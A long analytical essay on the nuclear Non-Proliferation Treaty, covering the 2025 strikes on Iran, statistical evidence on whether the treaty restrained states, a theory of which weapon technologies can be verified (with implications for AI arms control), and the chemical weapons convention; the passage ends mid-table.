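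Iran cites the strikes to justify refusing inspections. Mohammad Eslami, its nuclear chief, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections under threat of attack while declining to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iranian officials also argue that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets. Grossi replies that no state can ever suspend its safeguards obligations unilaterally. His legal position is stronger, because the treaty provides for withdrawal but has no clause for suspending inspections. In practice, any agreement on access would still have to address Iran's worry about targeting, and Grossi has offered gradual steps and better protection of confidential information.

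### Did force enforce the cap?

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid unanimously. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's plans for a weapon were vague until then, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme. That programme had produced no highly enriched uranium by 1991, so the raid may still have delayed a bomb.

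In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had built in secret with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Sabotage has a mixed record too. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Some strategists now propose similar sabotage against rival AI projects.

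Iran resembles Iraq more than Syria, since it has its own scientists and makes its own centrifuges. Those who think force upheld the cap can still point to solid results. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had shown no attempt to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium*. Diplomacy had stalled and Russia and China could block new sanctions, so in their view the realistic alternative to force was an Iran that stayed close to the bomb for as long as it liked.

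The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) attributes the strikes to Iran's uranium stockpile and its refusal to account for it. The stockpile was a good reason to worry, but the strikes came before the refusal. Until June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily and knew how much uranium Iran had declared. The questions Iran had failed to answer by then were about its older, undeclared work.

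The main argument against the strikes is that governments no longer know the size of Iran's dangerous uranium stock and would no longer have warning if Iran moved or enriched it. Opponents also fear the lesson other states will draw. Iran was a treaty member with inspectors in its plants when it was bombed, while North Korea left, tested a weapon and has not been attacked. An Iranian lawmaker, Abolfazl Zohrevand, argued in TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* that the strikes had already "pushed" Iran out of the treaty. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but other governments could reach the same conclusion.

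An inspection at Isfahan would reveal much more about whether the strikes worked than the absence of a known bomb or of visible rebuilding. Iran had no known bomb before the strikes either, and satellites could miss rebuilding because they cannot see into tunnels and a plant with 750 centrifuges is small. If inspectors found nearly all of the 440.9 kg of uranium at Isfahan, the loss of knowledge about it would have been temporary, and the damage to the enrichment plants would look like a gain. If uranium were missing from the tunnels, or centrifuges were running at a plant no inspector had visited, the strikes would have replaced a stock under inspection with one outside it.

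The effect on other states will be harder to measure. If governments refuse the Additional Protocol, put new plants underground or draft withdrawal laws, and give the strikes as their reason, that would support the fear that membership has lost its value. A general rise in hedging would not be enough, because Saudi Arabia and South Korea were talking about their own bombs before June 2025. For now, there is better evidence that the strikes caused the world to lose track of Iran's uranium than that they prevented a bomb. The IAEA documents the loss of knowledge directly, while whether the strikes prevented a bomb depends on what Iran's leaders would otherwise have done.

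Their internal records could show whether they had decided to build a weapon before the strikes, decided to because of them, or never decided. Researchers studying the Osirak raid had to wait 22 years, until Saddam fell in 2003, to learn much from Iraqi files and scientists.

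## How much of the restraint the treaty caused

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and nine exist. The difference is weak evidence that the NPT worked, though the treaty's supporters often credit it with the lower number. The treaty or something else may have held governments back, or far fewer of them may have wanted a bomb than Kennedy supposed.

Kennedy's warning was also conditional. According to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project, a reporter had asked whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He was explaining why the test-ban talks deserved the effort. Negotiators agreed on a partial ban within five months, so the condition for his warning, that the talks fail, was only partly met.

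The dates also weaken the case that the treaty caused the restraint. By 1970 five states had tested a weapon and Israel had probably built one, fewer than the ten Kennedy had forecast. The NPT took effect only in March of that year, so it cannot explain the shortfall unless the prospect of a treaty was already restraining governments. By 1975 India had also tested a device, bringing the total to six, or seven with Israel. South Korea had ratified the treaty only that April, and Japan had not yet ratified it.

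### Why the forecasts ran high

Kennedy had given a similar warning four years earlier, in a speech in Portland, Oregon, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Dave Epps Memorial Dinner* (1959). He rejected the assumption that few nations could match the science, industry and resources behind the American bomb. He concluded that many would soon have one because they were able to build it.

Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveyed six decades of American intelligence estimates and expert forecasts and found them far too pessimistic overall, with independent experts more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Early forecasters treated technology as the driving force and paid too little attention to intent, so they watched the rich industrial countries until China's test in 1964 showed that a poor country could build a bomb if it was determined enough. Every state that eventually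 got nuclear weapons had appeared on at least one list of suspects, but so had many that never got them.

American analysts also overestimated threats that no treaty restrained. A 1957 intelligence estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but according to Yusuf, the Soviet Union had four. Similarly, some of the nuclear powers predicted for the 1970s may have failed to appear because the forecasts were too high, not because the treaty restrained them.

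Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that the word "proliferation" misleads experts. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961, borrowing it from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by division. The metaphor suggests that nuclear weapons spread by themselves unless somebody intervenes. In his view, experts who think this way remember the states that surprised them by acquiring nuclear weapons and forget those that surprised them by showing restraint. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work.

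How effective the treaty appears depends on how many states one would expect to build nuclear weapons without it. If one expects every capable state to build a bomb, each one that abstains looks like a policy success, but there is much less restraint to explain if most states would find the weapons expensive, dangerous and unnecessary anyway.

### The states that were likeliest to join

Comparing the treaty's members with states that stayed out would be a better test than a forecast. Members have pursued nuclear weapons less often, but sceptics argue that this is because governments with no interest in the bomb were the most likely to sign. According to CSIS, the political scientist Richard Betts views the treaty as an effect of nonproliferation rather than a cause.

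An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states want the bomb, and that the treaty has no effect on any state. Of the 80 that don't want the bomb, 76 join. Of the 20 that do, ten join and ten stay out, and five from each group start a weapons programme.

Members with a programme = 5 out of 86, or 5.8 per cent

Non-members with a programme = 5 out of 14, or 35.7 per cent

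Membership appears to cut the chance of a programme by more than 80 per cent, although it did nothing. Statisticians call this selection bias.

There is good evidence of such selection in the treaties that create regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members ban nuclear weapons from their part of the world. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join these zones. States involved in military conflicts and states with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. These states also have more reason or more ability to build a bomb.

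Selection can also bias the comparison between members and non-members in the other direction. Danny Bressler points out in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* that some governments planning a weapons programme may have joined reluctantly, because allies pressed them or because they wanted civilian technology. Inspections and the threat of punishment might then have stopped them. A later government might also want the bomb after its predecessor had signed, and expelling the inspectors would alert everyone. If many such states joined, the members as a group wanted the bomb more than the simple sceptical account implies, and the comparison could understate the treaty's effect.

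The membership list doesn't show which states the treaty restrained and which would have abstained anyway, and governments have every reason to claim that they never wanted a weapon. Scholars also disagree about why states join. The chapter *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts their explanations into five categories: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. A state that joined because it felt safe would probably have forgone nuclear weapons without the treaty, but one that joined under pressure might not have.

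### Thirteen studies

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 quantitative studies that tested the link between the NPT and the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The seven-to-six split is weak evidence that the treaty had no effect. A study that finds no significant relationship has failed to detect an effect, and with so few weapons programmes to examine, it could easily miss a real one. The 13 studies are also not independent, since they all draw on the same short history. They differ in which programmes they count, when they date the start of each one and what else they control for.

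The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan have argued that coding a few events differently can weaken or even reverse a study's findings, CSIS reports. Hymans counted only ten dedicated weapons projects that began after 1970. If a researcher attributes seven to non-members and three to members, the treaty looks effective, but reclassifying two of the non-members' projects makes the split five to five.

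Researchers can disagree in good faith about how to classify a weapons programme. President Park's secret programme in South Korea began before the country ratified the treaty and continued for some months afterwards, so a researcher could count it as occurring outside the treaty, under it, or first one and then the other. Iran is harder to classify because outsiders still disagree about when, or whether, its government decided to build a weapon.

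### Comparing like with like

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with selection, using data from 1970 to 2000. Each observation is one country in one year, so a state can appear as a non-member in 1974 and a member in 1976.

Fuhrmann and Lupu first had to measure how inclined each government was to join the treaty, since governments vary widely in how readily they ratify agreements. They placed states on a scale based on their records on other treaties, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale by their votes. They combined this with other characteristics to estimate the probability that a state would have ratified the NPT.

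The study then matched members with non-members in country-years with similar estimated chances of joining. Comparing these pairs gives better evidence of the treaty's effect than comparing all members with all non-members. A regression on the matched sample, which adjusts for remaining differences, found that members were significantly less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, the estimated probability of pursuing weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

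The ratio is 5.8 to one, so membership goes with an 83 per cent lower yearly probability. Small yearly probabilities also add up. If each year were a fresh and independent chance to start a programme, the probability of at least one start in 30 years would be:

Outside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)³⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

Inside the treaty: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)³⁰ ≈ 29 per cent

These figures cannot describe the world's states in general. The NPT had more than 100 members for most of the period. At 1.14 per cent a year, 100 members would have started about 34 programmes in 30 years, but Hymans counted only ten worldwide.

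One likely reason is that weapons programmes last for years. CSIS describes the outcome as whether a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year, which could include every year a programme was running. A 15-year programme would then supply 15 positive country-years, and treating each as a new decision would count one programme as 15. The last row of the table shows what the same yearly figures would mean if every programme lasted 15 years, a length chosen for illustration.

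| | Outside the treaty | Inside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of pursuit in a year | 6.65% | 1.14% |
| Chance of at least one start in 30 years, if every year is independent | 87% | 29% |
| Share of states with a programme in 30 years, if each programme lasts 15 years | 13% | 2% |

The lower figures are much closer to history. Matching may also have pushed the estimates up, because it keeps states that resemble one another and drops many that have no good comparison. A country with no nuclear industry and no dangerous neighbour adds little to such a test. The estimates are therefore best read as a comparison between similar states in the sample, not as the odds that a typical country will seek a bomb or a prediction that 87 per cent of governments would do so if the treaty vanished.

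### The unmeasured wish for a bomb

The matching works only if the measured characteristics capture how much a government wants nuclear weapons. A government's general willingness to join treaties is an imperfect measure of this. India has joined many multilateral agreements but has always refused to join the NPT, because it wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure is imperfect. They tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. Their two yearly probabilities give a rough idea of how large. Suppose that the treaty has no effect, that only governments with a secret wish for the bomb pursue one, and that such governments are equally likely to act on the wish whether or not they have joined. The ratio between the two rates then equals the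 ratio between the shares of governments with the wish:

Share outside ÷ share inside = 6.65 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 5.8

If 5 per cent of the matched members secretly wanted a bomb, about 29 per cent of the matched non-members must have wanted one. After matching, a gap that size would be absurd for most omitted influences, such as a slightly wrong figure for national income. It is less far-fetched for the wish for a bomb, which states hide better than anything else and which is close to being what sorted them into the two groups. Israel, India and Pakistan, for example, stayed out and built weapons.

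The sensitivity test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Still, the sceptics' objection depends on a large difference in hidden intentions between states that otherwise look alike, and they have not measured one directly. Bressler calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but says that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data cannot settle it by any method of analysis. That seems right about the size of the treaty's effect. The evidence for its direction is stronger, because the case histories provide some support that the regressions lack.

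Even a perfect version of this test would miss part of the treaty's effect. CSIS describes two ideal experiments, rerunning history without the NPT and assigning membership to countries at random. Fuhrmann and Lupu's study imitates the second, which measures how joining affects the state that joins. But the treaty can also restrain non-members. A non-member whose neighbours have all given up the bomb has less reason to build one, and suppliers refuse it equipment under rules that grew partly out of the treaty. Both effects lower the rate of proliferation among non-members, which narrows the gap between them and members. Comparing the two groups could therefore exaggerate the effect of joining and still miss much of the effect of having a treaty.

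### What case histories can add

A regression can show that a state joined the treaty and did not build a bomb, but historians can examine which decision came first and what officials argued about in between. South Africa's case supports those who doubt that the treaty caused restraint, because the government dismantled its weapons before it signed. The treaty gave it a useful way to show others what it had done, but did not cause the disarmament. In Sweden, too, support for a bomb had faded before the government signed in 1968.

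Taiwan's case suggests the opposite, since it gave up reprocessing after both inspectors' findings and American threats. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty before it first tested a nuclear weapon.

Such histories make it harder to divide the credit between inspections and threats, because each can depend on the other. Suppose a government values the bomb at 2, and a weapons programme has an 80 per cent chance of being detected with inspectors and a 20 per cent chance without them. If the programme is detected, the government loses 5 if its protector would punish it and nothing if nobody would.

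Expected penalty with inspectors and a protector = 0.8 × 5 = 4

Expected penalty with a protector alone = 0.2 × 5 = 1

Expected penalty with inspectors alone = 0.8 × 0 = 0

The government forgoes nuclear weapons only when it has both inspectors and a protector. It would build them if either were removed, so both caused the restraint. In a case like this, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the restraint each one caused, although one can still ask what would happen if either disappeared.

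People who praise the NPT often have in mind the treaty combined with other restraints. Robert Einhorn, a former American arms control official, lists the treaty together with the norm it created, export controls, IAEA monitoring and the threat of sanctions in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, credits the United States and the international community with relative success in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, a broader claim than crediting the treaty itself. The evidence that the combination restrained states is much stronger than the evidence that the legal text did so on its own.

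Case histories also have weaknesses. Researchers tend to study governments that came close to a bomb or gave one up, and pay less attention to the dozens that never considered building one. Officials have reasons to misdescribe their motives afterwards. CSIS adds that secrecy makes it hard for historians, as it does for statisticians, to establish when a programme began or ended.

Japan's hawks and India's government both behaved as though joining the treaty would constrain them, which suggests that it is more than the scrap of paper pessimists call it because it has no means of enforcement. If signing bound nobody, a government that wanted a bomb would lose nothing by signing. Yet Japan's hawks resisted ratification to keep the option of building a bomb open, and India has put up with decades of restrictions on nuclear trade instead of joining and cheating. Iraq and Libya did join and cheat,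 which fits the judgement in *Non-Proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons* that the treaty has been mostly effective but may not stop a determined state. The treaty's own effect was probably greatest on governments like Japan's, which could build a bomb but had not decided whether to.

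## Which features of a technology make it controllable

The NPT can restrain a government like Japan's partly because inspectors can check Japanese nuclear plants and Japan can live with their visits. Not every weapon allows both. To find which features of a technology make the difference, Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the collusion theory of the NPT, and Tristan Volpe compared what states had managed to agree about 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

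### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Rivals in an arms race could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing on limits, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this mainly to monitoring. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can check that its rival is doing the same, but inspectors who see enough to confirm this may also learn how to defeat the forces they are inspecting.

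A simple condition captures the trade-off. Let d be the least access that inspectors need to detect serious cheating, and let s be the most access that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement with inspections is possible only if:

d ≤ s

If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected state will accept, both governments may want an agreement and still fail to reach one.

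Vaynman and Volpe argue that technology affects both quantities. Distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, determines d. They judge it by whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a dangerous microbe looks the same in a medical laboratory as in a weapons programme.

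Integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much sensitive information an inspection exposes beyond what is needed to check compliance. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let inspectors visit factories that make commercial ones. The inspectors may discover weaknesses that military surveillance drones share, learn how many armed drones the factory could produce in a war, and pick up design secrets that foreign competitors would like to copy. Inspectors at an enrichment plant would learn little about anything except enrichment.

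Almost every technology is dual use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements succeed. Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. Whether an agreement succeeds depends on how the two features combine. The table uses invented numbers for levels of access, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Isolated technology (s = 8) | Integrated technology (s = 4) |
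|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish (d = 2)** | Any access from 2 to 8 works, so prospects are best. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Access from 2 to 4 works, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish (d = 6)** | Access from 6 to 8 works, so inspections must be intrusive, but states can bear them. Example: nuclear technology | No level of access works, and Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Example: anti-satellite weapons since 1970 |

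### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe included every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or as a platform for carrying weapons. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. Five technologies changed so much that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two periods, for a total of 29 episodes. They treat drones, for example, as easy to distinguish until 2006 and hard to distinguish since.

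They used a written codebook to grade distinguishability as high or low in each episode, and graded integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. They then used treaties, negotiating records and internal government documents to judge whether states had faced the problems the theory predicts. The table counts the agreements listed in their results and shows their own grades for how well each episode supports the theory.

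| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, isolated | 2 | 2 | 2 strong |
| Easy to distinguish, integrated | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated powers) | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Hard to distinguish, isolated | 6 | 3 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Hard to distinguish, integrated | 5 | 1 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

All 18 episodes with an easily distinguished technology produced some agreement, compared with four of the 11 others. The gap is less impressive than it looks because one treaty can account for several episodes. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for instance, limited armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The count also includes agreements that later collapsed.

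Integration is more informative about the form an agreement takes. Where states agreed to limit integrated but distinguishable weapons, they either relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspectors. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The nuclear and chemical agreements, by contrast, depend on intrusive inspections.

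### Missiles, satellites and battleships

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet space facilities, but American intelligence analysts had estimated in 1962 that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both space and missile sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

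By the early 1970s, space launchers had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground, while long-range missiles now sat in hardened silos. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The silos were built to protect the missiles from attack and made them easier to identify only as a side effect.

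This case alone does not prove that the silos made the difference, because satellites also improved over the same years and the Soviet Union caught up with the American arsenal. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the clearer picture to physical differences between the rockets, which answers the objection about satellites but not the one about the balance of power.

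Anti-satellite weapons are a better test, because the same two governments were negotiating over them while limiting missiles. Until about 1970, satellites had few uses and American intelligence could usually tell what the Soviet ones were for. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. Engineers then built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others, which meant they could either repair a satellite or wreck it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for more and more tasks.

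When talks on an anti-satellite ban began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the ban cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Those talks failed in 1979, as did two further attempts in 1981–82 and 1987–89. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would disclose too much about American military and civilian systems.

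The Reagan report is weak evidence by itself, since an administration that disliked the idea of a ban had good reason to call it unverifiable. But the Carter administration wanted a ban, and its officials privately acknowledged in 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult. The timing of other treaties also supports Vaynman and Volpe. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979 and, in 1987, a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles and included intrusive inspections. Hostility between them cannot explain why they limited missiles but not anti-satellite weapons in the same years.

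States sometimes limit an arms race even when a treaty fails, however. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count anti-satellite weapons among the cases in which the two superpowers held back through a tacit understanding. Vaynman and Volpe looked for negotiated agreements, so their results leave out tacit restraint.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states can limit some weapons without inspectors. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that each of five naval powers could own. Battleships had heavy armour and very large guns, and shipyards built them differently from merchant ships, so intelligence services could follow their construction from outside the yards. Inspectors inside the yards would also have seen other things that navies wanted to hide.

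Foreign navies could count a country's warships more easily than they could measure their tonnage. Some Italian and Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the Washington Naval Treaty's limit of 10,000 tons per ship, which was hard to detect from outside. Being able to tell warships from freighters is therefore not enough to verify a limit on a warship's exact size.

### Why states could tolerate nuclear inspectors

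Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart by any measure, since they share the same plants and most of the same work. The NPT needed inspectors because, as an American official explained in 1967, intelligence agencies could often locate a nuclear facility but usually could not tell what went on inside.

States could accept inspections because nuclear technology is isolated. It has few military uses, its main civilian use is generating electricity, and safety rules keep its plants apart from other activities. An inspector with full access to an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet-bloc inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear companies, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials mentioned no wider military risk. They also saw that inspections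 could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

The gap in safeguards for submarine fuel fits this explanation, because a nuclear-powered submarine carries torpedoes, sonar and other secrets that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Iran's recent behaviour fits less well. Its nuclear technology is no more integrated than it was before the strikes of June 2025, yet Iranian officials now argue that inspectors' findings could guide bombers. The harm from disclosure depends on what an adversary is likely to do with the information, which neither distinguishability nor integration measures. In terms of the condition above, the strikes lowered s without changing the technology.

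### What politics explains better

Military usefulness explains why five states kept their weapons under the NPT while the others agreed to forgo them better than the physics of enrichment, which is the same in every country. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have found them too valuable to give up. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), reports that the weapons regulation researchers Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof also consider effectiveness arguably the most important factor.

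After interviewing 21 negotiators and other experts, Bennett (2025) similarly concluded in *Evolution of Treaties* that successful treaties mostly restrict weapons for which armed forces have better alternatives. The ban on blinding lasers fits this pattern. The 1922 limits on battleships fit it less well, because battleships were then the core of naval power. Governments limited them to avoid the cost of a naval race, and each kept a large fleet.

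Usefulness is also easy to judge in hindsight, since any weapon a state has given up looks dispensable. Bennett notes that the judgement can change. The war in Ukraine has made landmines and cluster munitions attractive again, years after many states banned them.

Stigma can help to ban a moderately useful weapon, especially one that maims or kills indiscriminately. It helps explain the bans on blinding lasers and landmines, but not SALT I or the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited weapons that the signatories were proud to own.

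Parity between rivals explains the timing of the missile talks at least as well as the silos do. Vaynman and Volpe accept that China seems unwilling to discuss nuclear limits before it catches up with the United States, and parity may explain this too. But states can agree to limits without parity. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and the NPT is more unequal still. Inequality seems to affect how long an agreement lasts more than whether states reach one. Japan resented its ratio and withdrew, which ended the Washington treaty in 1936. Bennett's interviewees also said that treaties suffer when states believe the agreements preserve other countries' lead.

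Agreements are easier to reach when few governments have to take part. Lamberth and Scharre argue that Cold War arms control benefited from having only two superpowers, which could agree between themselves and then bring others along. Having few suppliers helps for the same reason. This explains nuclear export controls better than distinguishability does, because a handful of governments could restrict enrichment equipment without inspecting anyone. Anti-satellite weapons don't fit the pattern, since only two states had to agree and they failed three times.

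A rule also works better when it leaves little room for interpretation. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany began the Second World War trying to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. The NPT benefits from a simple distinction, since a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, although latency blurs the line. SALT I and its successors worked with complicated numerical limits, but they involved only two states and applied in peacetime.

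Features of a technology usually change too slowly to explain why an agreement comes in one year instead of another. In a 2026 book, Vaynman attributes part of the timing to domestic politics. She argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, and that it affects how intrusive the monitoring is.

Some sceptics think politics alone determines whether a technology can be controlled. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, draws on the strategist Colin Gray to argue that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If so, better inspections would make little difference. The contrast between missiles and anti-satellite weapons counts against this view, because missiles are unlikely to have mattered less to the superpowers. A hostile state may also sign a treaty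 because it expects to gain from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states negotiate for advantage as well as for stability or disarmament, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

The evidence is consistent with the view that interests determine whether governments want an agreement and technology determines whether they can check it. Vaynman and Volpe claim no more than this, since they describe the effect of technology with everything else held equal and accept that political factors matter too.

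### How far the theory reaches

The two scholars who devised the theory judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support it and none contradicts it. The test was not very demanding, though. For 22 of the episodes, the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for agreement, so both an agreement and a failure can count in its favour. The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful NPT, for example, both count as strong support for the same prediction. The theory could still have failed in these cases if states had used a different kind of monitoring than it predicts or argued about different issues, but the same two scholars judged whether they had.

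The evidence on integration also depends on how individual cases are classified. Chemical weapons and modern biotechnology receive identical scores. For both, military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, armed forces make little use of the technology, and the civilian economy uses it widely. Yet chemical weapons are classed as isolated and biotechnology as in the dead zone, which happens to match the fate of the two treaties. Moving either one changes the result for the 11 episodes in which military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish.

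| Classification | Agreements among isolated technologies | Agreements among integrated technologies |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Chemical weapons moved to the dead zone | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Modern biotechnology moved out of the dead zone | 4 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

If chemical weapons are classified as in the dead zone, integration makes almost no difference to whether states reach an agreement. The theory fits the evidence better than in its published version if biotechnology is moved out of the zone, and its assumption that governments care most about military secrets is a reason to do so. Even so, a pattern that depends this much on one case is weak support for the theory.

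Motor vehicles are another doubtful case. They count as strong support because no agreement limits them, but the published results include no attempt to negotiate one, and few governments are likely to have wanted one. Hypersonic vehicles also lack an agreement, but the paper grades them as neutral. Without motor vehicles and biotechnology, the dead zone contains only cyber weapons, drones and space technology.

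Bennett thinks the entanglement of civilian and military uses is perhaps the strongest correlate of failure. But he relies heavily on Vaynman and Volpe's article, so his view does not independently confirm theirs. His interviewees agreed that many proposals must have failed before reaching formal talks but could not identify them precisely, so any list of failures is probably incomplete.

These weaknesses matter most for Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion about AI. They expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest that states concentrate on governing behaviour instead. They reason that military AI will look like civilian AI, and that inspecting it closely enough to tell the difference would expose systems used throughout the armed forces and the economy. The argument follows from their theory but goes beyond the cases they tested.

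They left out components (such as microprocessors), technologies that improve other weapons (such as electricity), and industrial production methods. They had a sensible reason to do so for the test, since most of these technologies would have fallen into the dead zone and inflated the support for the theory, even though states had little reason to limit them in the first place. But they also describe AI as an enabling technology, and Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, so the same rule would have excluded much of AI from the sample. The closest case in the sample is cyber weapons.

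Because the study left out microprocessors, it also did not test whether states could control AI through its hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), based on research done mainly for OpenAI's policy team, expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying limits on AI development that requires very large amounts of compute. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but think states could prohibit some applications if the rules were clear and compliance verifiable.

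A technology can also move from one group to another. Long-range rockets and firearms became easier to distinguish over time, while drones and space technology became harder. Missiles became easier to control because of how armed forces chose to deploy them, so how governments and companies choose to build and run AI could also affect how easy it is to control.

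## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles compared

Governments have also tried to cap chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, with rules that differ from the NPT's in what they forbid, what is counted and who inspects. The results also differ, which helps show what inspection and accounting add to a ban.

### A chemical ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and those that owned some had to destroy them. The convention exempts no member, so it has no equivalent of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections and has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

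The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose such as industry or medicine, in an amount that fits the purpose. A ban on the substances themselves would have closed factories. Phosgene, for example, killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The convention allows that use but prohibits putting phosgene in a shell. The wording also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it makes inspection harder because inspectors cannot measure what a chemical is intended for.

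They count quantities instead. The convention sorts certain chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which guide inspection and do not define chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for research and protection. For other chemicals, a plant must declare its activity above one yearly quantity and is open to routine inspection above another. The Schedule 2 figures in the table come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*. The others come from the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* and a companion list, both published by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention.

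| Chemicals | Example | Declared above | Inspected above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, special threshold | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
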